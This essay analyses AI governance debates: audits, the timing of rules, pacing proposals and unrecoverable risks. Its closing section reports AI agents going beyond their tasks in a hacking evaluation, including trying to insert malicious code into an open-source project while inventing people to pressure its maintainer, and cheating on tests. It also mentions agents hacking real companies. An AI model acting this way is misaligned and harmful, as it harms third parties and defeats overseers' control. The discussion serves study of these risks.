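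Government testing has problems too. In May, Ball put CAISI's budget at less than $10 million and complained that the White House had fired CAISI's new director for having worked at Anthropic. He also thinks governments have a conflict of interest, because their spies use software flaws that a model like Mythos would help companies repair. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should lead. It would transfer testing to private bodies only gradually, and would always let the government act if they failed.

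### Whether compulsory audits are still decentralized

A compulsory audit limits a developer's freedom, but whether it also gives anyone control over what the developer builds depends on who, if anyone, can block it.

| | Licensing | SB 53 | Ball's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer get approval first? | Yes | No | No | No, but large developers must register |
| Who checks its claims? | An agency | Nobody has to | A certifier, if the developer joins | An auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest |
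| Who can stop a model? | The agency | Nobody | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

Registration under the FRONTIER Act requires a form and a fee, and officials have no general power to refuse it. A verifier can't block a model it dislikes. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. Until then, judgement about the model is fairly decentralized, at least if there are several verifiers and they publish enough for outsiders to check their work. If there are only one or two verifiers, companies might treat their opinions as orders.

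The bill would centralize rule-making more than auditing. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, and the sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single national rule is simpler for companies, and Ball favours one, but it would end the competition between state laws that might show which rules work. A writer who trusts step-by-step correction should count that as a loss.

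The Secretary's emergency power is a form of central control, though with limits that the White House didn't face when it took Anthropic's models off the market in June. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary would have to give reasons in writing and might have to defend them in court. But the Secretary could keep renewing a final order by making a new finding each time. The bill would also forbid federal officials to restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, but they could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as trade or espionage.

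## When to make rules under uncertainty

A law on AI can come too early, before anyone knows what it should require, or too late to prevent the disaster that persuades people to pass it. Of the writers in this group, Ball argues most directly for erring on the late side. He gave his reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview published in December 2025.

### Ball's case for waiting

Ball starts from the claim that nobody yet knows what advanced AI will be like. For example, the models of 2025 couldn't easily learn a new skill on the job, such as operating a construction machine absent from their training data. Developers might solve this by giving a model an enormous working memory, perhaps 50 million tokens, which Ball thinks would change little for regulators. Or they might enable the model to keep updating its own parameters as it works, in which case a model that passed a safety test in March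 could behave quite differently by June. A law written for one of these futures might be useless in the other. The economics are also uncertain, since AI companies might end up like utilities or like Standard Oil.

A wrong guess matters because early rules tend to stick. Ball gives the example of open models, which he thinks could stop a few companies from gaining too much power, though he admits they might be a terrible idea. If a law drove their developers out of business before anyone knew whether they were, that check on the companies could be gone when people needed it.

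Ball also wants more confidence before imposing a policy on other people than before making a private bet. He bets on his view of the future in financial markets, but he doesn't think being 60 or 70 percent sure is enough for a law that affects many people. He says he would hold back even if he were emperor of the world, because he doesn't trust his intuitions that far.

Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one thing to patients but would choose another for himself. Patients may prefer the doctor's real opinion. Ball replied that asset prices are easier to predict than what will happen once AI agents are everywhere, and that policy mistakes hurt other people. That is a fair reason for humility, but Ball doesn't account for the harm waiting can do. If waiting allows a preventable attack, it also hurts people who didn't choose that policy.

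His last reason is that AI may change government itself. Ball imagines AI doing most technical administration, while a much smaller government makes the political choices. His model is the early United States, whose federal government had about 1,000 employees. He sees little point in expanding ageing agencies to cover a technology that may soon make better ones possible. This is the weakest part of his case, because better agencies help only if they exist before the danger does, and the AI that makes them possible may itself be dangerous.

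Ball makes an exception for threats that people already understand well. Mathematicians are nearly certain that a large enough quantum computer would break the encryption that protects banking and private messages, and they know what to do about it. The US government has standards for post-quantum cryptography, and Apple has built it into iMessage. Ball puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, though he thinks those problems are less sharply defined.

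This example is convincing partly because of its certainty, but also because new encryption doesn't stop anyone from building a quantum computer and does no harm if nobody ever builds one. Toner's stockpiles of protective equipment have the same advantage, so she and Ball can agree on preparing defences early, even against uncertain threats. Their disagreement about when to restrict developers is harder to resolve.

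### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin mainly worries that people who wait for a clear view of the danger will act too late. Rules need staff, tests and procedures, which take time to build. California's record supports him. The text of SB 1047 appeared in February 2024, and the state's first frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect almost two years later, in January 2026. Even counting from the release of the first reasoning model in September 2024, California took about fifteen months to get a fairly modest law into force.

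Wiblin also thinks early rules let people learn. A government could act more like a technology company, releasing a first version, watching what happens and improving it every year. Waiting for AI to settle down may be hopeless, because it will probably keep changing. But he acknowledged that legislatures often pass a rule and then neglect it. Ball added that a democratic government is supposed to react to what the public wants.

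SB 53 soon tested the argument about learning on a small scale. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model since the law took effect. Within a day an organization called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law by not following its own safety policy. Ball discussed the dispute in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* but took no side, because he was advising an organization that was writing a report on the law. He did think the dispute showed that the law lacked a trusted body to settle such questions. He compared the law to making Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

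Ball already knew about this gap. Early drafts of SB 53 had required audits, and he thought legislators were probably right to drop the requirement because it was so undeveloped. Still, within weeks the law had produced a public example of a weakness that had been theoretical, with little downside. By July, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced a federal bill with compulsory audits. That is roughly how Wiblin hoped early rules would work, although Congress hasn't passed the bill.

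Waiting to make rules can also lock in a bad arrangement. Ball's own example is the agricultural revolution. Some evidence on height, nutrition and bone density suggests that early farmers were worse off than the hunter-gatherers before them, and that landowners gained lasting power over everyone else. Historians dispute this, as Ball says. But if it is right, people were stuck in a bad arrangement for a very long time, though no regulator had imposed it. Wiblin suggested that hunter-gatherers might have done better if they could have coordinated to prevent it, although farming eventually led to modern industry.

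### How Ball's position has moved

How well a policy of waiting for evidence works depends on how people respond when the evidence arrives. Ball has changed his position often enough for readers to check how he responds to new evidence.

| Date | What had happened | Ball's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | California published SB 1047 | Strongly opposed |
| August 2024 | Legislators amended the bill | Moderately opposed |
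| September 2024 | OpenAI released its first reasoning model | Expected dangerous abilities much sooner |
| 2025 | California considered SB 53 | In favour |
| February 2026 | AI was helping to build new AI models | No compulsory safety standards yet, but independent checks within a year or two |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announced Mythos | Urgent work on defence, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
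| May 2026 | The White House was informally screening models | Delayed release for some models, under published limits |

In his first article on SB 1047, he called the bill an effort to strangle AI. He objected to a new regulator, to liability rules he considered premature, and to defining dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Then he tried OpenAI's o1-preview and concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were close. By the time of his interview, he thought larger versions of existing systems could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

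He seems to have responded to evidence, but other factors may also explain his support. SB 53 was a milder bill, without the parts of SB 1047 he disliked most, except the computing threshold. He had also come to understand its supporters better. So he might have supported something like SB 53 even if reasoning models had never appeared.

Some of Ball's apparent change of mind may also be a change in what he felt able to say. In an April 2026 essay, reposted as *Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"* (2026), he complained that for two years anyone who took AI risks seriously had to be careful how they talked about them to avoid suspicion.

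In his April essay, Ball predicted that hostile groups or governments would have the abilities of Mythos, or better, within a year or two, and that no scheme of nonproliferation would prevent this. GLM-5.3 came out in August with at least some of those abilities, so his timeline was, if anything, too long. He also couldn't see how such abilities could spread without causing some significant security crises. The October rush of software flaws fits that forecast reasonably well, although the feared mass attacks had not happened by the end of the month.

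Ball also used Mythos to defend SB 53. Critics had called the law an attempt to control AI, but he argued that it is based on the assumption that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, so hospitals and utilities need early warning of what developers are seeing. In the same essay he called for tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The two positions are consistent only if the controls are meant to slow a rival at the frontier, since he had already said that such controls can't keep a given ability from spreading.

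Nearly all of Ball's changes of mind have been towards a larger role for government. That should make him a little uneasy, because someone who can predict which way he will next change his mind should usually move partway there now. He could answer that his beliefs about the danger have changed less than the policies he supports, and that he always planned to support stronger rules as the technology became clearer. He would then need to show that the delay between seeing a danger and supporting a rule against it is short enough.

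### The role for government he accepted after Mythos

Ball's May 2026 essay for Hyperdimensional accepts something he would probably have rejected two years earlier. He takes it as a starting point that a model which advances the ability to find software flaws shouldn't go to the public as soon as it is ready. He wants the state to have a "structured, publicly legible, and clearly bounded role" in deciding how long it waits. For the following few months, he proposed this:

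1. CAISI, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies write tests for one ability, finding software flaws, and set a limit beyond which the risk is unacceptable.
2. The limit can't be lower than the level of the best open-weight model anywhere in the world, and it rises whenever a better one appears.
3. Testers try each new model with no safeguards, with the safeguards trained into it, and with the company's full set of protections. The final score is an average of the three.
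4. A company whose model improves in other ways, but not at finding flaws, can release it without delay.

The rule about open models is a clever answer to lock-in, because a restriction ends once the ability is freely available, without anybody having to repeal it. Under this rule, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 would have freed American companies to release any model that was no better at finding flaws. But the least cautious developer of open models would set the standard for everyone else.

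The averaging is harder to defend. Suppose a model scores 90 with no safeguards, 40 with only the trained ones and 20 with all of them. Its average is 50, the same as a model that scores 50 in every test. But a thief who stole the first model and removed its safeguards would have a much better hacking tool than one who stole the second.

Ball doesn't want the government to do this job alone for long. He thinks a regulator that could restrict models by itself would be tempted to keep the best ones for the state, and would invite political interference. He would bring in the licensed private verifiers he has long favoured, under a federal law that also required the kind of disclosure California requires. He also wants a larger version of Project Glasswing and public money for research into provably secure software.

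Three months earlier, he had doubted that officials could design any useful safety standard, and thought that trying would probably make things worse. In May he was asking agencies to write one quickly. The change is smaller than it looks, because cybersecurity was already on his list of exceptions. People can define, test for and repair software flaws. He was still far from supporting a general standard for whether an AI is safe.

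### A small model of early and late action

Some invented numbers help clarify the disagreement between Ball and Wiblin. Suppose acting early is certain to do 1 unit of harm and has a 50 percent chance of producing a bad rule that gets locked in and does another 10. The expected harm is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, acting early is better when waiting would raise the probability of catastrophe by more than 6/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points.

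If *c* is the certain cost, *q* the chance of a bad rule, *L* the cost of that rule and *H* the harm of the catastrophe, the break-even point is

(*c* + *qL*) / *H*

The table keeps *c* at 1 and *H* at 1,000.

| Chance of a bad rule | Cost of a bad rule | Expected cost of acting early | Act early if waiting adds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 0.6 points |
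| 50% | 100 | 51 | 5.1 points |
| 5% | 1,000 | 51 | 5.1 points |
| 50% | 1,000 | 501 | 50.1 points |

If a bad rule is merely expensive, acting early is justified even when waiting would raise the risk of catastrophe only slightly. If waiting would raise that risk more, uncertainty about rules justifies it only if getting locked into a bad rule would also be catastrophic, or close to it. Ball thinks it can be, since he ranks concentrated power as the largest long-run risk. His position is consistent, but it gives him a strong argument only against rules that could plausibly lead to lasting domination. An agency with power over every new model might lead to that, but it is hard to see how a duty to publish safety tests would. Ball ended up close to this view, opposing the regulator in SB 1047 and supporting the disclosure in SB 53.

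He could also defend waiting by arguing that early rules wouldn't reduce the risk. If officials would only make safety worse, as he suggested in February, then waiting adds nothing to the probability of catastrophe, and even a rule that imposes little burden is a mistake. This argument depends on how competent officials are, which uncertainty about the future of AI doesn't settle. It is also easier to test, because people can examine a particular agency's record.

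Waiting also leaves open the option of acting later. Suppose an early rule would cut the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a later rule would work just as well if the warning came in time. If the warning has an 80 percent chance of coming in time, waiting adds 0.4 points of risk, which is below the break-even point of 0.6, so Ball is right to wait. If the chance is 50 percent, waiting adds 1 point and Wiblin is right. The two options are equal at 70 percent.

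That makes the speed of AI progress very important. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November report in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. In February, Ball's most conservative forecast for automated research was that noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months, compared with every three or four at the time. California took about fifteen months after the first reasoning model to bring a law into force. In that time, a company could release four or five better models at the February pace, or between eight and fifteen at the pace Ball forecast.

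Late rules can be bad as well. Ball feared for years that a dramatic demonstration of AI's dangers would make policymakers panic. The export controls of June 2026, which took Anthropic's models off the market, suggest he was right. Suppose waiting has a 50 percent chance of leading to an emergency rule that costs 1, and such a rule has an 80 percent chance of being bad, which costs another 10. Waiting then has an expected cost of 4.5, excluding any catastrophe. That cuts the extra cost of acting early from 6 to 1.5, and the break-even point from 0.6 points to 0.15.

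Early measures do the least harm when officials can easily drop them. Ball mentions a banking notice called a "matter requiring attention", which does little harm if it turns out to be mistaken. A supervisor uses it to tell a bank that something breaks no rule but could get out of hand, and they talk again in six months.

### The proposals to pace AI research

OpenAI paused its training for a while after its agents hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman later said companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden". Toner wants an adaptation buffer for a similar reason.

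A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

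Others have defended the same approach in more general terms. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI called "radical optionality", in which governments invest now in the tools they might need in a later crisis. RAND, a research organization, has a similar strategy for the United States, which includes emergency plans for officials and ways to verify international agreements.

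These proposals seem to suit Ball's argument well because they keep choices open, but some of the tools would be more dangerous than others. A switch that could stop a company's automated research gives the government a good deal of power even while the switch is off, whereas a method for measuring how much computing power the company uses for that research gives the government information.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His argument favors waiting to slow down until researchers can learn enough from the models, and he thinks they now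 can.

His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. As Anthropic's chief executive, he also has a commercial interest in which kind of slowdown the law requires.

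The wait would probably slow AI progress less than it appears to. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so their work would slow but not stop. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland estimates would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if kept up throughout this period. He works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project and would prefer a pause now, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

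The model above gives a rough way to judge a two-month delay. Suppose that two extra years would cut the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and that shorter delays help in proportion. Two months would then cut it by about 0.4 points. If the rule has the same lock-in risk as in the original example, this falls short of the break-even point of 0.6. If the rule expires automatically and the harm from a bad version is only 2, the break-even point drops to 0.2 and the delay is worthwhile. The agency's power to extend the wait could delay things much longer, but it would also make the rule harder to get rid of.

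The proposal also has some appeal for people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. Narayanan expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every well-defined research task, and he thinks this helps people stay in control. A closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, could remove that protection. He considers the loop a better target for regulation than computing power. If he is right that companies are far from closing it, a ban on doing so would barely restrict their work for now.

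Amodei's position on state laws fits better than Ball's with Wiblin's argument about learning. Amodei, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Ball would rather have one national framework replace the state ones, which means a mistake in it would apply everywhere.

Ball has changed his position on pacing. In February he opposed, for the time being, legal limits on what laboratories could do with the products of automated research. By the time he spoke to Berruezo, he was open to a delay of six to twelve months. That is longer than Amodei's initial wait, though Amodei's would apply again to each much stronger model. Ball's warning about a tyrannical power grab applies most directly to the agency that could keep extending such a delay.

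Buterin proposed his soft pause in January 2025, well before the letter. Like the signatories, he asked people to set up a way to pause AI development before they needed it. He would probably object to Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause, since he distrusts plans that depend on the right side building powerful AI first.

Toner developed her case for limited delay with misuse in mind, and it applies only partly to AI takeover. A 60-day wait would give outside evaluators time to test a model before it started work on its successor, but it would be far too short to solve alignment. Its value therefore depends on whether the agency would extend it if the tests went badly.

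## Errors that cannot be corrected

Extending a wait after a bad test result is ordinary trial and error, and it works because the people who ran the test are still in charge when the results come in. Some failures of advanced AI might leave nobody in charge. Fixing problems as they appear could therefore work for years and still end in disaster if one of them cannot be fixed.

Nielsen gives an example from nuclear weapons. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but scientists could learn from the mistake. In 1946 physicists had correctly concluded that such an explosion couldn't set the atmosphere on fire and end almost all life on Earth. If they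 had been wrong about that, nobody would have been left to learn from the error.

### What trial and error needs

Trial and error works when people survive the mistake, somebody notices it, it develops slowly enough for people to respond, and those who want to fix it still have the power to.

Aviation comes close to the ideal. A crash is obvious at once and costs the airline a great deal. Nielsen says airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Leaded petrol was a much harder case because the harm was hard to see and the companies had more power than their victims. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* recounts how the makers of leaded petrol resisted regulation for more than fifty years while lead built up in the blood of hundreds of millions of people. Humanity survived, and governments eventually acted.

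| Condition | Catastrophic misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive | Usually, though perhaps not an engineered pandemic | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Somebody notices | Yes, once an attack happens | With difficulty, because each step looks convenient | Only if the AI fails to hide its plans |
| There is time to respond | Often for hacking, less often for a fast-spreading virus | Yes | Depends on how fast AI improves |
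| People can still act | Usually | Less and less | No |

The case for decentralized adaptation holds up best against misuse. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, attacked people with sarin, a nerve gas. Nielsen cites a historian who says police found enough of it to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens, and the police could still raid the cult afterwards. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

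With gradual disempowerment, people have plenty of time to correct mistakes but less power to do so each year. A country might keep holding elections for decades without anyone being able to say when voters lost their influence. Nielsen doubts that a society could simply turn off Facebook or X if it decided they did more harm than good, because too many powerful interests have grown up around them. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* treats handing control to AI as a possible moment of lock-in, even when people choose to do it.

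A completed takeover fails the last condition by definition. An attempted takeover by a weak or clumsy system might meet all four conditions, so much depends on whether such an attempt comes before a completed one.

### How small risks add up

If each step in AI development carries a chance *p* of a failure that nobody can undo, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A step might be the release of a much more capable model. The formula assumes that the risk is the same at each step and that the steps are independent.

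| Chance of unrecoverable failure per step | Chance of surviving 20 steps | Chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |

A 1 percent risk of ruin may seem acceptable to somebody deciding about one model, but a society that accepts that risk 20 times has nearly a one-in-five chance of ruin.

People who trust adaptation can reply that the risk should fall as people learn. If it starts at 5 percent and each step is 20 percent less risky than the one before, the chance of surviving 20 steps is about 78 percent, compared with 36 percent if the risk stays constant. Further steps barely lower the 78 percent. But people have to learn from failures they survive, and those failures have to resemble the fatal one closely enough to teach something about it. Learning to stop chatbots from insulting people may teach very little about stopping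 an AI takeover.

By the same calculation, a delay that spreads 20 steps over 40 years instead of 10 helps only if the extra time makes each step safer. Central control also carries a risk that accumulates. An authority with a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny has an 18 percent chance of doing so within 20 years.

### Bostrom's black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity keeps drawing and cannot put a ball back. Bostrom doubts that the present world could cope with a black ball that was cheap and easy to use, because governments can't watch everybody, no authority can restrain every government, and among billions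 of people a few would use it.

He concludes that a civilization would need, in words that Toner quotes, "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general ability to deal with black balls. In some cases it would need the surveillance before anyone had invented the technology. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for evidence, because the first clear evidence of a black ball might be the catastrophe.

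Toner says it isn't clear whether Bostrom was recommending this or only exploring a possibility. She still calls the paper probably her least favorite on existential risk. People often ask her what the alternative is, and she gives a three-part answer in a footnote:

- If black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed.
- People in AI safety concentrate too much on solutions to black balls, and don't seem to care how bad those solutions would be in a world without any.
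- There may be a few pure black balls, but there are probably many dark gray ones, whose danger depends on how society is organized, and it would be a mistake to treat all of those as black.

Her best point is about gray balls. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, thought one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. His remarks, published in a book, led at least two people to produce plausible designs. Nielsen thinks nobody has built such a bomb because the nuclear powers control the fissile material fairly well, so institutions have kept a very dark ball from turning black. But those institutions are a small group of governments practicing nonproliferation, so a gray ball can call for central control too.

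Mirror bacteria are a better example for Toner. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, and some scientists think immune systems would not recognize them. Several researchers who had been working towards them published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work. They acted before anyone had made the organisms, and without worldwide surveillance. Their decision was more effective because few other people had the skill to continue, an advantage that superintelligence could remove.

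Her remark about doom does not answer Bostrom, because she accepts that adaptation would probably fail in the case he describes. Whether she is right to accept this depends on how well surveillance would work. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance of a black ball, and that one would destroy humanity 90 percent of the time. If worldwide surveillance cut the 90 percent to 70, it would reduce the total risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. That would not justify a 5 percent chance of a permanent tyranny nearly as bad as extinction. But if surveillance cut the 90 percent to 10, it would reduce the total risk by 8 points, which would justify the same chance of tyranny even if tyranny were just as bad as extinction.

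So Toner needs to show that black balls are very unlikely or that surveillance would mostly fail to stop them. She suggests both but doesn't argue for either at length. Her argument that AI is getting cheaper gives some support to the claim about surveillance, since monitoring a cheap technology gets more invasive and less effective as it spreads.

Nielsen thinks people should examine Bostrom's hypothesis on its own merits before applying it to superintelligence. In *Which Future?* he asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 nobody could have ended humanity. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense, and by 2026 biotechnology had put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. His account is consistent with Toner's view that institutions affect how dangerous an invention is, but it is less comforting because he describes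 destruction getting cheaper.

### Toner's limit on adaptation

Toner reconciles her two beliefs by applying them to different dangers. She trusts adaptation to deal with misuse if people act quickly, but she is "much less sanguine" about takeover.

Toner doesn't promise success against misuse either. She warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or that the companies running power and water systems could prove extremely hard to reform. Each of these problems could leave an adaptation buffer too short even if society faced only one threat at a time.

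Misuse and loss of control are hard to address separately because the same models create both dangers. More developers and more open models give outsiders a better chance to study AI and build defences against criminals. They also lead to more attempts to build systems that might escape control, and the small risks from each attempt compound. A policy that works well against misuse could therefore be a mistake overall.

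Toner has the beginnings of an answer, because she is open to export controls and chip-based verification when they target the frontier, and both involve some central control. Her position is consistent, since society can adapt to what has already spread while applying some control to the most advanced systems. But it means she trusts gradual correction least for the danger that people who fear extinction usually fear most.

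### Ball on incentives and intelligence

Ball puts more trust in gradual correction because he thinks a hostile superintelligence is unlikely. He argues that an AI would gain more from business than from war, and he told 80,000 Hours that intelligent beings tend to look for arrangements that benefit everyone.

The East India Company, a business that conquered much of India with its own army, is a counterexample. It chose between trade and force according to which was more profitable. An AI's incentives would likewise depend on how much humans could offer it and how well they could resist.

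Ball also said he doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment as such. He admitted that if he is right about incentives, a world where alignment is solved will be very hard to tell from one where it isn't, because AI will be producing a lot of wealth in both. If the two worlds look the same until an AI no longer needs people, nobody will notice the failure in time to correct it.

Ball also argues that intelligence has limits. In his essay *2023*, named after the year in which he worked out these views, he asks readers to imagine a dry planet that is about to get rain. He doubts that any intelligence could predict exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years, because no calculation would be faster than the natural process itself. He argues that much useful knowledge is similarly hard to calculate in advance, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time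 and money. He writes that he would support a ban if he believed an AI could master molecular engineering overnight.

One reply, *what if superintelligence is just weak*, objects that an AI doesn't have to be all-powerful to be dangerous, only better than people. It compares AI to a tiger cub, which its owner should judge by what it will be able to do in a year. It argues that by the time AI runs laboratories, armies, factories and a billion robots, it won't need to predict every river. A commenter adds that if Ball's obstacles ruled out extinction by AI, they would also rule out humans causing their own extinction.

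Ball's argument about speed is stronger. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* calculates that 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of thinking in a day. They would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a factory to open. If progress depends heavily on such processes, a takeover within days is much less likely and people have more time to respond.

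But extra time is valuable only if people keep the power to use it. When Rob Wiblin suggested that AI might run most of the military, Ball said his experience in government made him doubt it. He thought connecting all the equipment would take 15 or 20 years, and that no democratic leader would have a reason to hand over control. He found autocracies harder to predict. In *2023*, though, he imagines a future model, Claude 10, that American infrastructure depends on so heavily that people can hardly picture turning it off. Its successor would learn from its training data that humans were dependent and less intelligent. Ball says nobody knows how much harder alignment would be then. This scenario is very close to the future his critics worry about.

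He calls alignment a problem to "muddle through" with constant small improvements, and rejects the idea that developers must get it right on the first try. He expects markets to help, because people won't give important work to a model whose judgment they don't trust. His critics answer that customers can only reward the good behavior they see, and nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned rather than just behaving well while watched. They also say that muddling through assumes every failure is recoverable, and that developers may not know when they have built the first system that could fail irrecoverably.

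### Nielsen on power without rebellion

Nielsen finds a rogue superintelligence plausible but thinks the argument about it distracts people from a larger danger. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who understands nature well enough to cure diseases also understands it well enough to cause them.
2. Superintelligence will greatly speed up that understanding.
3. Militaries, idealists or criminals will build versions that answer dangerous questions, or remove the safeguards from existing ones.
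4. A world full of obedient AI could therefore still discover a cheap way to destroy itself.

If Nielsen is right, Ball could be correct about incentives and humanity would still be in great danger. Nielsen also thinks much alignment work makes things worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped set off the race to build more powerful systems.

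Nielsen would rather make the world safer than try to make AI safe. Societies deal with fire this way. Nobody puts safeguards on matches, but as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, inspections and alarms. Companies have little reason to pay for most such protection. They fix dangers that quickly hurt their own customers, as in aviation, but do much less about harms that fall on strangers or take decades to appear. Nielsen expects many harms from superintelligence to be of the neglected kind.

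In a postscript to his 2025 essay, Nielsen offers a good criticism of his own view. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen replies that it would be foolish to assume government will improve fast enough this time. His reply is fair, since those institutions took thousands of years to develop.

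A harder problem for him is that his argument points towards Bostrom's conclusion. If the danger comes from what superintelligence lets anybody do, then spreading access to it also spreads the danger, and decentralized defences have to cover every possible attack. His answer is surveillance with built-in technical limits, such as a way for inspectors to verify a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. But he says that nobody yet understands enough to design a whole system of this kind. Until someone does, he, like everyone else, has to choose between trusting an authority and accepting the risk.

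### MacAskill on muddling through

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill objects to the method itself. He argues that the transition to superintelligence will be too fast and too large for humanity to "just muddle through". He sees a lot of merit in solving the most urgent problem, then the next, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. But he expects many huge problems to arrive together, and he thinks people working this way would have no good way to decide which to tackle first. They might, for instance, speed up AI to cure diseases when they should slow it down to become wiser and safer.

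The point about problems arriving together is persuasive. Suppose a society's institutions can deal with two major problems a year. If one new problem appears each year, they can keep up. If five appear, the backlog grows by three a year, however good each solution is. Toner likewise admits that she wouldn't like humanity's chances if several threats arrived within a few years. Having more people work on solutions would help, which is an argument for decentralization, but some problems need the same few legislators or biologists.

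MacAskill wants people to aim for "viatopia", a halfway condition from which humanity could find its way to an excellent future. He prefers this to a blueprint for a perfect society because he thinks every generation's utopia looks terrible to its descendants. Viatopia would have very little catastrophic risk, many options still open, and ways for better arguments to win over time. Toner could accept nearly all of this. But MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which would make a mistake in its design hard to correct. He calls his list of viatopia's features provisional, and it doesn't yet provide a way to choose between speeding AI up and slowing it down.

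### Two warnings in 2026

All of these writers could defend their positions much more easily if serious warnings reliably came before disasters. Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence about whether they do.

One incident happened during a hacking challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents went beyond their task in 10 of the runs and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

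AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering what was happening. But the behavior had begun on July 25, and nobody had been watching the runs live. AISI also had an earlier hint, having found in a previous analysis that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests.

After the incident, the institute began building live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A similar search at Anthropic covered four other incidents, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. People therefore found some of the 2026 warnings only by going back to look for them.

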